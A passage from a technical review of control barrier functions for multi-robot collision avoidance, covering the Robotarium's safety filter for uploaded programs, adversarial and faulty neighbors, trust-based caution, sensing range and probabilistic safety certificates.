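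Recent methods still use braking as a last resort, usually without claiming a guarantee. Kim and colleagues apply maximum deceleration when a robot's constraints conflict. *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* has the robot stop, and notes that stopping respects the actuator limits but does not by itself satisfy the barrier condition.

Braking is the simplest example of a backup manoeuvre, a fixed response that the designer chooses in advance. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* describes the general method, in which the robot predicts at every step what would happen if it started the manoeuvre now. Its filter allows only commands that keep the manoeuvre safe. The robot can then always start the manoeuvre, so it always has a safe command.

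This approach requires extra computation and shrinks the safe set to the states from which the chosen manoeuvre works. A robot that can only brake in a straight line must keep more distance than one that can also swerve. In a team, the prediction also has to include the neighbors, so the guarantee depends on their carrying out the predicted manoeuvres.

Stopping can also leave robots safe but stuck. Wang and colleagues call this a deadlock, in which a robot stands still although its nominal controller commands it to move. In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023) write that deadlocks arise from symmetry, for example when two robots reach a doorway together. Their method adjusts the robots' speeds beforehand so that one goes first. Wang and colleagues instead steer all the stuck robots to the same side so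 that they circle around each other, but this does not help a robot that has no allowed command.

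## Running strangers' code safely: the Robotarium

In most of the physical tests so far, the researchers who ran the robots also wrote the controllers. At the Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, anyone can submit a program over the internet, and a team of small wheeled robots runs it with a barrier filter in place.

The first version of the Robotarium was a tabletop with up to 20 robots. The full laboratory, which opened in August 2017, cost $2.5 million and has an arena of about 3.7 by 4.3 metres for up to 80 palm-sized robots (Maderer, 2017, *Robotarium*).

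Magnus Egerstedt founded the Robotarium to help researchers who could not afford robotics equipment. He reports in *Robotarium* (2020) that even in his own busy laboratory, the robots moved less than 5% of the time.

Opening a laboratory to everyone puts its hardware at risk. A teaching laboratory can limit students to a few settings of a fixed controller, but Egerstedt argues that a research laboratory must also run strange and bad programs, because learning that an idea fails is often useful. In the early days, users' programs broke many robots. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that when robots run around the clock, even a small chance of collision makes a collision almost certain eventually.

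Egerstedt found the usual collision-avoidance methods unsuitable for the Robotarium. Many push robots apart with a virtual force that grows steeply at short range, which would keep robots from working close together. Others work better when given a robot's destination, but nobody at the laboratory knows where an uploaded program is meant to send the robots.

### From upload to wheels

A submitted program goes through these steps:

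1. The user registers, develops the program in the Robotarium's simulator and submits it through the website.
2. The laboratory's software checks the program for errors and puts it in a queue.
3. When its turn comes, the robots leave their chargers and drive to their starting positions.
4. The program runs on the laboratory's server. It reads the robots' positions from an overhead tracking system and computes a velocity command for each robot.
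5. The barrier filter replaces these commands with the closest ones that meet the constraints.
6. The server sends the filtered commands over WiFi, and a controller on each robot turns the wheels accordingly.
7. The robots return to their chargers, and the user receives the data and a video.

The chargers are wireless because of an accident with the earlier metal rails. Maderer reports that a group of robots once crowded onto the same charging station, shorted the rail and sprayed sparks across the room.

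The check in step 2 was originally more ambitious. Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, describe a safety score that the server calculated by simulating each program 50 times, with random errors in the robots' motion, starting positions and measured positions. For each robot, the simulator added up the kinetic energy lost in collisions as a measure of damage. The score was

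S = 1 − D/D_max,

where D is the team's total damage and D_max the most the laboratory would accept. A similar score limited the damage to any single robot. If all the scores were positive, the program could run without the barrier filter. In 2020, users could still have the filter switched off if they convinced the staff, in simulation or by email, that their program was safe.

With the filter switched off, safety rests on a statistical estimate instead of a proof. If 50 simulated runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as one run in 17, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate is also of little use for a program that behaves differently on the real robots.

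### The constraint on velocity commands

The original filter treats each robot as a single integrator, so the command u_i is the velocity of robot i. With x_i for its position, the barrier function for a pair is

h_ij = ‖x_i − x_j‖² − D_s²,

and the barrier condition with κ(h) = γh becomes

−2(x_i − x_j)·u_i + 2(x_i − x_j)·u_j ≤ γh_ij.

For two robots driving straight at each other, the left side is twice their distance times their closing speed. Pickem and colleagues use a safety distance of 8 cm as an example. With that distance and a γ of 1 per second, the robots may close at up to 8.4 cm/s when they are 20 cm apart, 1.8 cm/s at 10 cm, and not at all at 8 cm. Similar constraints keep every robot away from the edges of the arena.

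In this model, the filter always has a solution, even in a crowd, because standing still makes the left side of each constraint zero, and the right side is never negative inside the safe set. The model ignores inertia, which is reasonable for a 60-gram robot with a top speed of 10 cm/s but less so for heavier or faster machines.

### One server filters every robot

The Robotarium's filter is centralized. Pickem and colleagues state that the server solves one QP for the whole team. They also timed a decentralized version in which each robot considers only neighbors within 20 centimeters. At most 26 other robots fit within that distance, which limits the size of each local QP.

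| Robots | Centralized, per step | Decentralized, per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 40 | 11.6 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 100 | 78.0 ms | 5.4 ms |

At 100 robots, the centralized filter would update about 13 times per second, while the tracking camera takes 30 images per second. The decentralized figures come from a single computer that solved all the local problems, with the total time divided by the number of robots. The experiments show that barrier filters work on real robots, but because no robot filtered its own commands, they don't test whether robots can divide the constraints among themselves using only what they sense.

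A newer robot, GTernal, can filter its own commands. In *GTernal*, Kim, Davis and colleagues gave it seven distance sensors and a small onboard QP with one constraint per sensor. The QP treats whatever a sensor detects as stationary. If all the robots run it with a suitably reduced κ, each pair splits its pairwise constraint, as in the decentralized certificate.

In one test, four robots crossed the arena past three obstacles that the tracking system could not detect. In another, three robots swapped places on a circle. No robots collided in either test. The sensors each have a 25-degree field of view, so together they cover less than half of the robot's surroundings. The onboard filter backs up the central one, which depends on tracking and the wireless network.

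### Swapping places

In the laboratory's standard demonstration, robots are instructed to drive straight through the same point. In the spring of 2016, four robots swapped places on the tabletop with the filter updating about 20 times per second. Ten robots did the same in a later experiment, with the filter updating more than 30 times per second. Egerstedt's 2020 talk includes a run with 35 robots in the large arena. In such runs, the robots begin to circle the middle, sometimes clockwise and sometimes counterclockwise, although nobody programmed them to.

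Visitors' programs are a better test of the barrier certificates because their designers did not have the certificates in mind. A formation controller from the University of Texas at Dallas and a rendezvous algorithm from the University of Illinois both treated robots as points that cannot collide. They ran successfully on real robots once the Robotarium added the certificates and converted their velocity commands for wheeled robots.

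### Failures and repairs

Robots still sometimes collided despite the proof. Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) write in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* that slipping wheels and lost wireless messages kept the laboratory from running unsupervised. When robots collided, a human operator had to mark the experiment for a repeat.

A version of the filter rewritten in terms of wheel speeds allows for each wheel turning up to 5 radians per second faster or slower than commanded, a fifth of its maximum speed. For every pair of robots, the filter finds the wheel error that would reduce h fastest and tightens the constraint by that amount. Because the error's effect on h is linear, the filter only has to check four extremes, in which each wheel is either as fast or as slow as the assumption allows.

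To test this, Emam and colleagues had 22 robots cross a circle repeatedly. At least one pair was too close for a total of 138 seconds with the standard filter, but never with the robust one. The robust filter raised the average computing time only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds.

The guarantee covers only errors within the assumed range, so it doesn't cover a wheel that jams at full speed. With the margin, a robot at the boundary can no longer satisfy the constraint by standing still, because a wheel error could still carry it closer to another robot. It has to back away, which may be impossible if it has neighbors on opposite sides.

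The new filter also tends to change a robot's direction rather than its speed, which makes deadlocks less likely. When robots get stuck on the way to their starting positions or chargers, the server sends them to a random point for a while and then back toward their destinations. It can do this because it has those destinations, which it doesn't have during a user's experiment.

Later records suggest that the laboratory now needs little supervision. *The Robotarium: Automation of a Remotely Accessible, Multi-Robot Testbed* (2021) reports that users submitted 3,402 experiments in one year, of which about 26 (0.76%) failed and needed human help. In a later three-day trial, ten GTernal robots completed 453 experiments, 211 of them from users. People stepped in six times, always because tracking errors had prevented a robot from charging. Kim, Davis and colleagues attribute those errors to construction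 work on the building.

These failures happened during docking, when the server deliberately switches the filter off. The charging stations are so close together that the barrier constraints would push robots away from them.

By September 2020, the Robotarium had about 1,200 registered users, but 40% had never run an experiment and many used only the simulator. Outside researchers had published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers with experiments from the laboratory. The 2023 overview *The Robotarium* describes the laboratory as free for research and teaching.

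### An untrusted program and a trusted filter

The safety proof holds whether the user's command û comes from a careful controller, a faulty one or one designed to wreck the robots. In the QP, û appears only in the quantity to be minimized, ‖u − û‖², and not in the constraints. The set of permitted commands depends on where the robots are, and the filter always picks from that set. The filter checks each command just before the robots receive it, so the laboratory doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

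In the rendezvous experiment from Illinois, one of the six robots was "malicious", meaning that its program tried to stop the others from meeting. The visitors' algorithm had to cope with this disruption, but not with collisions, because the malicious robot's wheels received only filtered commands and so it could not ram the other robots. A robot that doesn't run the filter is a different problem, which the Robotarium avoids by controlling every robot in the arena.

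The guarantee shifts trust from the program to other parts of the system:

- **Tracking.** The filter calculates with measured positions, so a wrong position leads to a wrong constraint.
- **The motion model.** When Pickem and colleagues compared the early robots with the standard model of a two-wheeled robot, they moved at 81% to 86% of the predicted speed and turned at only 46% of the predicted rate. The researchers corrected the simulator accordingly, which reduced its average error along a test path to 5 millimetres.
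- **Wheels that obey.** A robot has to receive its command and carry it out. In early endurance tests, the software on a robot froze three times in about 400 charging cycles.
- **The filter itself.** Users must not be able to change or remove it. Georgia Tech's *Robotarium Python Simulator* includes barrier certificates that users can call in their own programs, but a user can delete such a call. Only a filter outside the user's program protects the robots from that program.

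The filter protects the hardware, but it can keep an experiment from achieving its purpose. A rendezvous algorithm steers all the robots to one point, which the filter must prevent. Robots can never reach a formation with gaps smaller than the safety distance, and a deadlock can end an experiment without any damage. The recorded motion results from both the user's controller and the filter, so a researcher has to know when the filter intervened before drawing conclusions about the controller.

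### Attacks on the system around the filter

*The Robotarium*, a poster by Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues, presents barrier certificates as the laboratory's defense against cyber-physical threats. They do protect against attacks that arrive as motion commands from an uploaded program. But an intruder who took over the server could switch the filter off, and one who falsified the tracking data could make the filter steer robots into each other while every constraint appeared to hold.

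The project therefore treated security as a separate problem. Egerstedt's *Safe and Secure Open-Access Multi-Robot Systems* lists three lines of work: barrier certificates, formal verification of control code, and protection against cyber attacks between machines. A poster from the same project by Egerstedt, Ames and colleagues proposes "HoneyBots", decoys that attract attackers so the laboratory can develop defenses against them. It also suggests varying the level of verification according to how much a user is trusted, and having users supply safety certificates for their own code.

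Simpler precautions limit what an outsider can reach. In 2016, staff screened applicants by hand, and users could not control the robots live but only submit programs to run on the laboratory's server. Egerstedt said in 2020 that the Robotarium had suffered several cyber attacks, and that these kept the university's IT office constantly nervous.

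## Robots that do not cooperate

Outside a laboratory like the Robotarium, which filters every robot's commands, a robot may meet machines that run other software, that have broken down, or perhaps that someone has sent to ram it. It cannot rely on any of them to do the braking that a decentralized certificate assigns to them.

### Unresponsive, adversarial and faulty neighbors

*Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) classifies neighbors by how their motion affects the pair's barrier function h. A cooperative neighbor always chooses commands that let the barrier condition hold. An uncooperative neighbor moves as if the other robot were not there. An adversarial neighbor never moves in a way that increases h.

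An unresponsive neighbor doesn't help avoid collisions, but it isn't trying to cause them, and a robot can often predict its motion by extending the neighbor's current path. A robot facing an adversary has to allow for every command that the adversary's motors can produce.

A faulty robot can behave like an unresponsive neighbor or like an adversary. If its brakes fail and it coasts, it moves at constant velocity, as an unresponsive neighbor would. If its throttle sticks, it may accelerate straight at another robot, as an adversary would. A compliant robot that has no information about what failed must therefore make the same assumptions about a faulty neighbor as about an adversary.

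A robot may not be able to tell from behavior alone what kind of neighbor it is dealing with. Parwana and colleagues point out that a cooperative robot can look uncooperative while a third robot is forcing it to move. Similarly, an adversary approaching from far away looks like an unresponsive robot whose destination lies in that direction.

### Counting only one's own brakes

If only robot i brakes when the head-on pair is 1.5 metres apart, and robot j continues at 1 m/s, they are still closing at 1.4 m/s when they reach the safety distance. If neither changes course, their centres meet one second after robot i starts braking, just as it stops.

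Robot i can protect itself from a neighbor that does not cooperate by treating it as an obstacle moving at constant velocity. The barrier function is then based only on robot i's braking ability.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cai, Cao and colleagues give each robot this barrier function for obstacles and the cooperative one for teammates.

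With an acceleration limit of 1 m/s², robot i needs two seconds and two metres to cancel a closing speed of 2 m/s by itself. The boundary of the safe set therefore moves from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. From there, robot i brakes to a stop in the first second and reverses in the second. It ends where it began, backing away at 1 m/s with its neighbor half a metre in front. It must then keep backing away or move aside, so it needs free space and the ability to reverse at least as fast as its neighbor moves.

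For two robots with equal brakes, this doubles the room they need beyond the safety distance. The increase is larger for a robot with weak brakes. In the earlier pair with limits of 1.5 and 0.5 m/s², the cooperative boundary is also at 1.5 metres, but the agile robot on its own would need 1.8 metres and the slow one 4.5 metres.

The guarantee holds only while the neighbor doesn't accelerate toward the robot. An unresponsive neighbor may still speed up or turn, as pedestrians often do.

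### Allowing for the worst command

To be safe from an adversary, robot i has to assume that its neighbor will accelerate toward it as hard as it can. For the head-on pair, with robot i braking at 1 m/s², the four assumptions below lead to very different distances:

| Assumed behavior of the neighbor | Fall in closing speed | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 2 m/s per second | 1.5 m |
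| Keeps its velocity | 1 m/s per second | 2.5 m |
| Speeds up at 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s per second | 4.5 m |
| Speeds up at 1 m/s² | none | no distance is enough |

In the third row, robot i needs four seconds to cancel the closing speed. By then it is reversing at 3 m/s, 4 metres behind its starting point. In the last row, the adversary can match anything robot i does along this line. Robot i could escape only if it moved aside or had a higher top speed.

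Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, turn this idea into a general condition for teams. They split the rate of change of h into one contribution from each agent. The compliant robots then have to choose commands u_i for which

Σ_compliant ∇_i h·(f_i + g_i u_i) + Σ_adversaries m_j ≥ −κ(h) + η.

Here ∇_i h is the gradient of h with respect to robot i's state, and f_i and g_i describe its motion as before. The number m_j is the lowest contribution that adversary j can make at that instant within its actuator limits, which a small linear program computes. The compliant robots must offset the sum of these worst cases. Because m_j is a lower bound, the condition also covers an adversary that acts less harmfully or a faulty robot that acts randomly.

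For robots that command acceleration, the same condition applies to a function that combines h with its rate of change.

The margin η has two parts. The first bounds how much the condition can change between measurements, while a real filter holds each command and the robots keep moving. It grows with the length of that interval. The second bounds the effect of disturbances such as wind.

The compliant robots don't need a central computer or synchronized clocks. Each one broadcasts its current command, and the others use the latest value they have received. For an adversary, they use m_j in place of a broadcast command.

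### Two simulations with pursuers

The first simulation by Usevitch and Panagou used five unicycle robots. Three compliant robots followed a moving formation past fixed obstacles while the other two each chased the nearest compliant robot. The pursuers had half the speed limit of the compliant robots (2 against 4) and half the turning limit (1 against 2). Each robot updated its command about every 0.01 seconds. With the full condition, the compliant robots stayed within their safety limits throughout.

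The researchers then repeated the run with η set to zero, which ignores both sampling and disturbances, and the combined barrier function briefly crossed into the unsafe range. Assuming worst-case behavior from the adversaries is therefore not enough if the filter neglects these errors. The run removed both parts of the margin at once, so it doesn't show whether sampling or disturbances caused the violation.

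The second simulation had eight double integrators moving in three dimensions among ten spherical obstacles. Four were compliant and could accelerate at up to 2 along each axis. The other four were pursuers with a limit of 1.5, and at least two of them chased the same robot. The compliant robots updated their commands about every 0.07 seconds, with random deviations of up to 0.03 seconds. Again, none of them violated a safety limit.

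When a compliant robot's QP had no solution, the robot fell back on the command that increased h as much as its actuators allowed. The published plots mark such moments for one robot in each simulation. The main theorem did not apply at those moments, because it assumes that the QP has a solution. Usevitch and Panagou prove that the fallback keeps the team safe if, everywhere near the boundary, the compliant robots can increase h more than the adversaries can decrease it. They don't show that the simulations met this condition.

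The pursuers also headed for their targets without working together to trap them, so they were not the most dangerous pursuers possible. The condition protects against any sequence of commands as long as the compliant robots can satisfy it, but a clever adversary could pass up a chance to do immediate harm in order to create a state in which they can't.

### A surrounded robot

The guarantee assumes that the compliant robots know which robots are adversaries. Usevitch and Panagou leave detecting misbehavior to other methods. Mistaking an adversary for a compliant robot is serious, because the compliant robots would then rely on the commands it broadcasts instead of allowing for the worst command it could execute.

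The compliant robots must also have a command that meets the condition at all times. Usevitch and Panagou give two simple examples in which a compliant robot has no such command, even though the robots can change their velocity instantly. Adversaries surround the robot in one example and pin it against an obstacle in the other.

Three adversaries are enough to surround a faster robot. Suppose they are evenly spaced around it, each 0.55 metres away, and the safety distance is 0.5 metres. The robot is still safe, but neighbouring adversaries are only 0.95 metres apart, and it needs 1 metre to pass safely between them. The adversaries can now move inward as slowly as they like, because the robot's higher speed could only have helped it escape before they closed the ring.

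A barrier for each pair does not prevent uncooperative robots from leaving another robot without an allowed command. Compliant neighbors can do the same, as in the corridor example, but they can make room once they notice the problem. According to Usevitch and Panagou, it is still an open question for general nonlinear systems which starting states guarantee that a robot will never be trapped.

### Faster pursuers

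The compliant robots in both simulations could outmanoeuvre their pursuers. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated aircraft that can't. It defines a barrier in terms of time instead of distance. The time is how soon a neighbor could hit the aircraft if the neighbor attacked with full effort while the aircraft kept its current velocity. The aircraft must keep this time above a threshold for each neighbor. For the head-on pair at 1.5 metres, a neighbor that accelerated at 1 m/s² would reach the safety distance in 0.45 seconds.

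Eight aircraft flew between random points on a sphere for 50,000 simulated seconds, either undisturbed or with three pursuers. The researchers compared their barrier with one based on distance, after tuning both. The number of collisions per 100 seconds was:

| Pursuers | No filter | Distance barrier | Time barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Top speed 10% below the aircraft's | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
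| Top speed 50% above the aircraft's | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 |

Against the slower pursuers, both filters prevented at least 95% of collisions. Against the faster ones, the distance barrier prevented only about a quarter of collisions and the time barrier about 60%. About 1,270 collisions still occurred over the whole run with the time barrier. The aircraft also reached their waypoints at only 30% of the unfiltered rate with the distance barrier and 58% with the time barrier.

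The time barrier had a smaller advantage when the aircraft flew in formation. Slow pursuers then caused no collisions under the distance barrier and 0.028 per 100 seconds under the time barrier. Fast pursuers caused 5.14 per 100 seconds under the distance barrier and 4.67 under the time barrier.

An exact version of the time barrier would protect against every attack, provided that an allowed command always existed. It takes too long to calculate in flight, so the researchers assumed one style of pursuit and trained a neural network to estimate how much time is left. They state that the guarantee does not apply to this version, because the network can overestimate that time.

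### Worst-case assumptions among friendly robots

A robot may also plan for the worst because it doesn't know what its neighbors will do next. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a worst-case filter on uncrewed boats that do not share their intentions. When two boats are exactly at the safety distance, the filter makes a boat retreat as fast as its neighbor could approach. The method therefore assumes each boat can move at least as fast as its neighbor.

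Paine and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters between boats that all used this filter. None ended in a collision, which they defined as coming within 3 metres, and 174 were near misses within 10 metres. Routes were 25% longer than when a boat crossed the area alone. Since every simulated boat was trying to avoid the others, these numbers measure how much caution lengthens a route more than how well the filter protects against an attack.

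Paine and colleagues also tested three uncrewed boats alongside a boat whose human driver deliberately ignored some right-of-way rules. The four boats crossed paths for about an hour, and the uncrewed ones avoided each other and the crewed boat. The driver mostly tried to go straight across, so the crewed boat was unresponsive by the definitions above, although Paine and colleagues describe this as a test with adversarial contacts.

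*Safe Decentralized Density Control of Multi-Robot Systems using PDE-Constrained Optimization* (Niu and Notomista, 2025) makes the same assumption for teams that must spread out over an area while avoiding a danger zone. Each robot knows its neighbors' positions but not their next commands, so it assumes that all of them will make their most dangerous move. If it cannot fully offset those moves, it offsets as much as it can and loosens its constraint by exactly the shortfall. Niu and Notomista tested the method with four quadcopters.

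Loosening the constraint keeps the local problem solvable, but safety then depends on another condition on the whole team. Checking that condition requires information about robots outside a robot's neighborhood, so Niu and Notomista suggest using the condition to tune the controller beforehand rather than during operation.

*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the worst-case condition to new kinds of safety requirement, such as "at least r of these p constraints must hold". It replaces the single number h with a symmetric matrix and counts a state as safe if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The compliant robots again offset the adversaries' worst commands and add a margin for sampling.

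A weak point of the extension is that its definition of an adversary assumes one command is the worst for the whole matrix. One command may reduce one eigenvalue while a different command reduces another, in which case no single command is the worst in every respect. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no simulations.

### Can an adversary earn trust first?

Under worst-case assumptions, a robot keeps extra distance even from harmless neighbors. Parwana and colleagues instead let a robot adjust its caution to what it observes. They use the barrier condition with κ(h) = γh, and each robot keeps a separate γ for each neighbor. A trust score between −1 and 1 determines how γ changes. Positive trust increases γ, so the robot may approach the neighbor faster, while negative trust reduces γ.

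The score combines two observations:

- **Room to respond.** The robot calculates the most harmful motion by the neighbor that it could still offset. The further the neighbor's actual motion is from this limit, the higher the score.
- **Direction.** A neighbor earns trust by turning away from the robot more than its own task requires. If the robot doesn't know the neighbor's destination, it can start by assuming that the neighbor is heading for it.

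The trust score is positive if the room to respond is above a chosen threshold and negative otherwise. The direction then makes the score stronger or weaker.

In a simulation, three compliant robots drove to their targets while an adversary chased one of them and two unresponsive robots crossed the area. Each compliant robot started with γ = 0.8 for every neighbor. With trust-based adjustment, the compliant robots stayed close to their planned paths and arrived on time without a collision. When γ stayed fixed at 0.8, they were pushed far off their paths and did not reach their targets.

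The chased robot's trust in the adversary was positive at first. Parwana and colleagues explain that the initial γ was so cautious that even the adversary left plenty of room. An adversary can therefore earn trust, and this one did so without any attempt at deception. (The paper gives the threshold in this simulation as 1.0, which would make positive trust impossible under its own formula, so the published settings are probably misprinted.)

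The simulation did not include an adversary that behaves well until it is close and then attacks. The paper's definition of an adversary also excludes such a robot, because it requires that an adversary never increase h.

In theory, earned trust cannot cause a collision, because h still cannot fall below zero. But the proof assumes that the robot can carry out any command, and Parwana and colleagues leave actuator limits to future work. The robot also has to predict its neighbor's motion. In the simulation, it assumed that a neighbor's velocity would change by at most 10% in each 0.05-second step, but a neighbor that attacks suddenly could change velocity by more than that.

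The head-on pair shows what an attacker could gain when brakes are limited. Suppose robot i uses the cooperative certificate and the pair is closing at 2 m/s. With γ = 1, the certificate starts to require braking at 2.9 metres, where robot i could still cancel the closing speed by itself. If robot j has earned a γ of 10, braking starts only at 2.1 metres. That leaves robot i 1.6 metres before the safety distance, but it needs 2 metres to cancel the closing speed alone. If robot j then doesn't brake, robot i can't prevent a violation by braking. A barrier that counts only robot i's own brakes would avoid this problem, because its boundary stays at 2.5 metres whatever the value of γ.

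Robot i also cannot withdraw its trust all at once. Reducing γ tightens the constraint, and a sudden reduction could leave the robot without an allowed command, so Parwana and colleagues derive a limit on how fast γ may fall. They note that if adversaries surround the robot, γ would even have to keep rising for the QP to stay solvable, until h reaches zero and a collision is unavoidable.

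## What each robot must know about its neighbors

Robots that cooperate fully can still collide if they are wrong about where their neighbors are. The pairwise constraint contains the relative position and velocity of two robots, and the safety proof assumes that both know these exactly at every instant. It also assumes that each robot knows about every other robot close enough to need a constraint.

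### How far a robot must see

Wang and colleagues calculated a radius beyond which robot i can ignore all other robots:

D_N = D_s + (∛(2(α_i + α_max)/γ) + β_i + β_max)² / (2(α_i + α_min))

Here β_i is the robot's speed limit, and the subscripts min and max mark the lowest and highest limits in the team. A robot must know these team-wide bounds in advance, but not each neighbor's individual limit.

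The proof compares how fast h can fall with how fast the constraint allows it to fall. Beyond D_N, the highest closing speed that the pair can still cancel exceeds any closing speed they can reach by at least the cube-root term. So h is at least that term, and the allowed rate of fall, γh³, is at least 2(α_i + α_max). Even if both robots accelerate toward each other as hard as they can, h cannot fall faster than that. The constraint therefore holds whatever the two robots do, and the QP can leave it out.

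With a safety distance of 0.5 metres, acceleration limits of 1 m/s² and speed limits of 2 m/s, D_N is 8.3 metres for γ = 1 and 5.2 metres for γ = 100. No value of γ brings it below 4.5 metres, because two robots closing at 4 m/s need 4 metres to brake, plus the 0.5 metre safety distance. A robot with a shorter sensing range has to drive more slowly. If it can detect neighbors only within 3 metres, the pair can brake in time from a closing speed of at most 3.2 m/s, or 1.6 m/s for each robot.

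Wang and colleagues suggest choosing γ so that D_N fits the sensing range. A larger γ leaves the robots less time to react. Two robots closing at 4 m/s start to brake 7.15 metres apart with γ = 1, when they are 0.66 seconds from the boundary of the safe set. With γ = 100, they start at 5.05 metres, only 0.14 seconds from the boundary. A small error in what they know about each other can use up that time.

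The formula also requires each robot's top speed in any direction. Wang and colleagues limit each component of the velocity separately, so a robot with a limit of 2 m/s can drive diagonally at 2.8 m/s. Two such robots driving diagonally at each other are slightly outside the safe set at 8.3 metres, a distance at which they can ignore each other under the formula. The radius also assumes that both robots brake, so it is too small for a robot that has to rely on its own braking.

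Walls and other robots can block the view. A hidden robot may be well inside D_N, but without a measurement of it, the QP has no constraint for avoiding it. To be safe, a robot can assume that another is about to appear at the edge of what it can see. If a corner hides everything more than 2 metres away, the two robots could brake in time from a closing speed of at most 2.4 m/s. A robot that expects oncoming traffic at 2 m/s would then have to slow to about 0.4 m/s.

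### Aircraft that agree on a manoeuvre

Sensors can measure a neighbor's position and velocity but not the command it is about to carry out. Ground robots don't need to know this command because they divide each constraint in advance. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) uses a different division for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop because they must keep a minimum speed.

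A barrier based on distance alone is not valid for these aircraft, because they need room to turn away. Squires and colleagues therefore choose a backup manoeuvre, such as a steady turn, and base h on the closest the two aircraft would ever come if both started the manoeuvre now.

With three aircraft, the first may be unable to avoid both neighbors if its manoeuvre is a right turn for one and a left turn for the other. Squires and colleagues require each aircraft to use the same manoeuvre in all its pairs. Inside the safe set, that manoeuvre satisfies every constraint at once and respects the actuator limits, so a centralized QP always has a solution.

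That QP needs the nominal command of every aircraft, and sending these commands many times per second could crowd out other messages. To avoid this, the researchers calculate the slack M that a pair's barrier constraint would have if both aircraft flew the manoeuvre. Each aircraft may then depart from its part of the manoeuvre as long as the departure uses at most M/2. The constraint is linear in the commands, so the two departures together use at most M and the joint constraint holds. An aircraft that flies the manoeuvre uses none of the slack, so each local problem also has a solution. Splitting the braking constraint equally does not guarantee a solution, as the example of the middle robot in the corridor showed.

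In a simulation, 20 aircraft on paths that would have led to collisions kept their distance from one another. The method removes only the need for aircraft to send each other their commands. Squires and colleagues still assume that each aircraft can sense the state of every other one.

### Turning a measurement error into a limit on commands

Real measurements contain errors. To account for them, *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) requires each pair of robots to be safe with at least a chosen probability σ, and turns this requirement into a linear constraint on commands.

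The derivation is easiest to follow for two robots on a line that command their velocities directly. Let x be the true gap between them, R the safety distance, and w their closing speed. With h = x² − R², the barrier condition becomes

w ≤ γ(x² − R²)/(2x).

The robots know only a measured gap, so x is a random quantity and a given closing speed meets the condition with some probability. The right side grows with x. The probability is therefore at least σ exactly when the condition holds at the gap e that the true gap exceeds with probability σ:

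w ≤ γ(e² − R²)/(2e)

The robots can calculate e from the measurement and the error distribution before they solve the QP, so the constraint is again linear in their commands.

Suppose the measured gap is 1 metre, R is 0.5 metres and γ is 1 per second. Each robot's measured position is off by up to 0.1 metres, with all errors in that range equally likely.

| Required probability σ | Gap e used in the constraint | Highest closing speed |
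|---|---|---|
| Errors ignored | 1 m | 0.375 m/s |
| 0.9 | 0.889 m | 0.304 m/s |
| 0.99 | 0.828 m | 0.263 m/s |
| 1 | 0.8 m | 0.244 m/s |

The first row applies the ordinary certificate to the measured gap. If the robots approach each other at the speed it allows, they violate the true constraint half the time, because the true gap is below 1 metre half the time. The last row allows for the worst possible error. It restricts the robots only slightly more than requiring a probability of 0.99, but it works only because the errors have a known maximum. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so Luo and colleagues cut the distribution off at a point that depends on σ. When the distribution is unknown, conformal prediction can estimate a bound from past errors.

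A pair that meets the constraint with probability σ is safe with at least that probability, since violating the constraint does not always lead to a collision. The full constraint also has a term for bounded disturbances such as wind, and two robots can divide the full constraint into shares as before.

In two dimensions, the published constraint sums one condition per axis and so subtracts R² twice. Even with perfect measurements, it would keep the robots 1.4R apart, although the paper describes it as identical to the ordinary certificate in that case.

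Luo and colleagues tested the method in simulation. Six wheeled robots with a top speed of 0.1 m/s swapped places while subject to random disturbances of up to 0.07 m/s. Two robots collided under the ordinary certificate, which treated the noisy measurements as exact, but none collided under the probabilistic certificate with σ = 0.9. In a later test of a decentralized version with equal shares, two robots moved without reacting to the others. The remaining robots avoided them, though one had to take a long detour.

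No collisions occurred in 50 random trials with teams of different sizes. Eleven simulated drones with position errors of up to 0.2 metres also formed the letters M, S, F and T in turn without colliding. The computation took less than 2 milliseconds per drone.

### From one pair at one moment to a whole mission

The probability σ applies to one pair of robots at one time step, so it guarantees much less over a whole mission. Luo and colleagues give a bound of σⁿ for n steps, assuming that outcomes at different steps are independent. For a filter that updates 20 times per second with σ = 0.9, the guaranteed probability that one pair stays safe for 5 seconds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The simulated robots did far better, but the guarantee explains almost none of the difference.

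To guarantee 99% safety for one pair of robots over 1,000 steps, the pair's chance of failure at each step must be about one in 100,000. A team of 20 robots has 190 pairs, so to guarantee 99% safety for the whole team, each pair's chance of failure at each step must be about one in 19 million.

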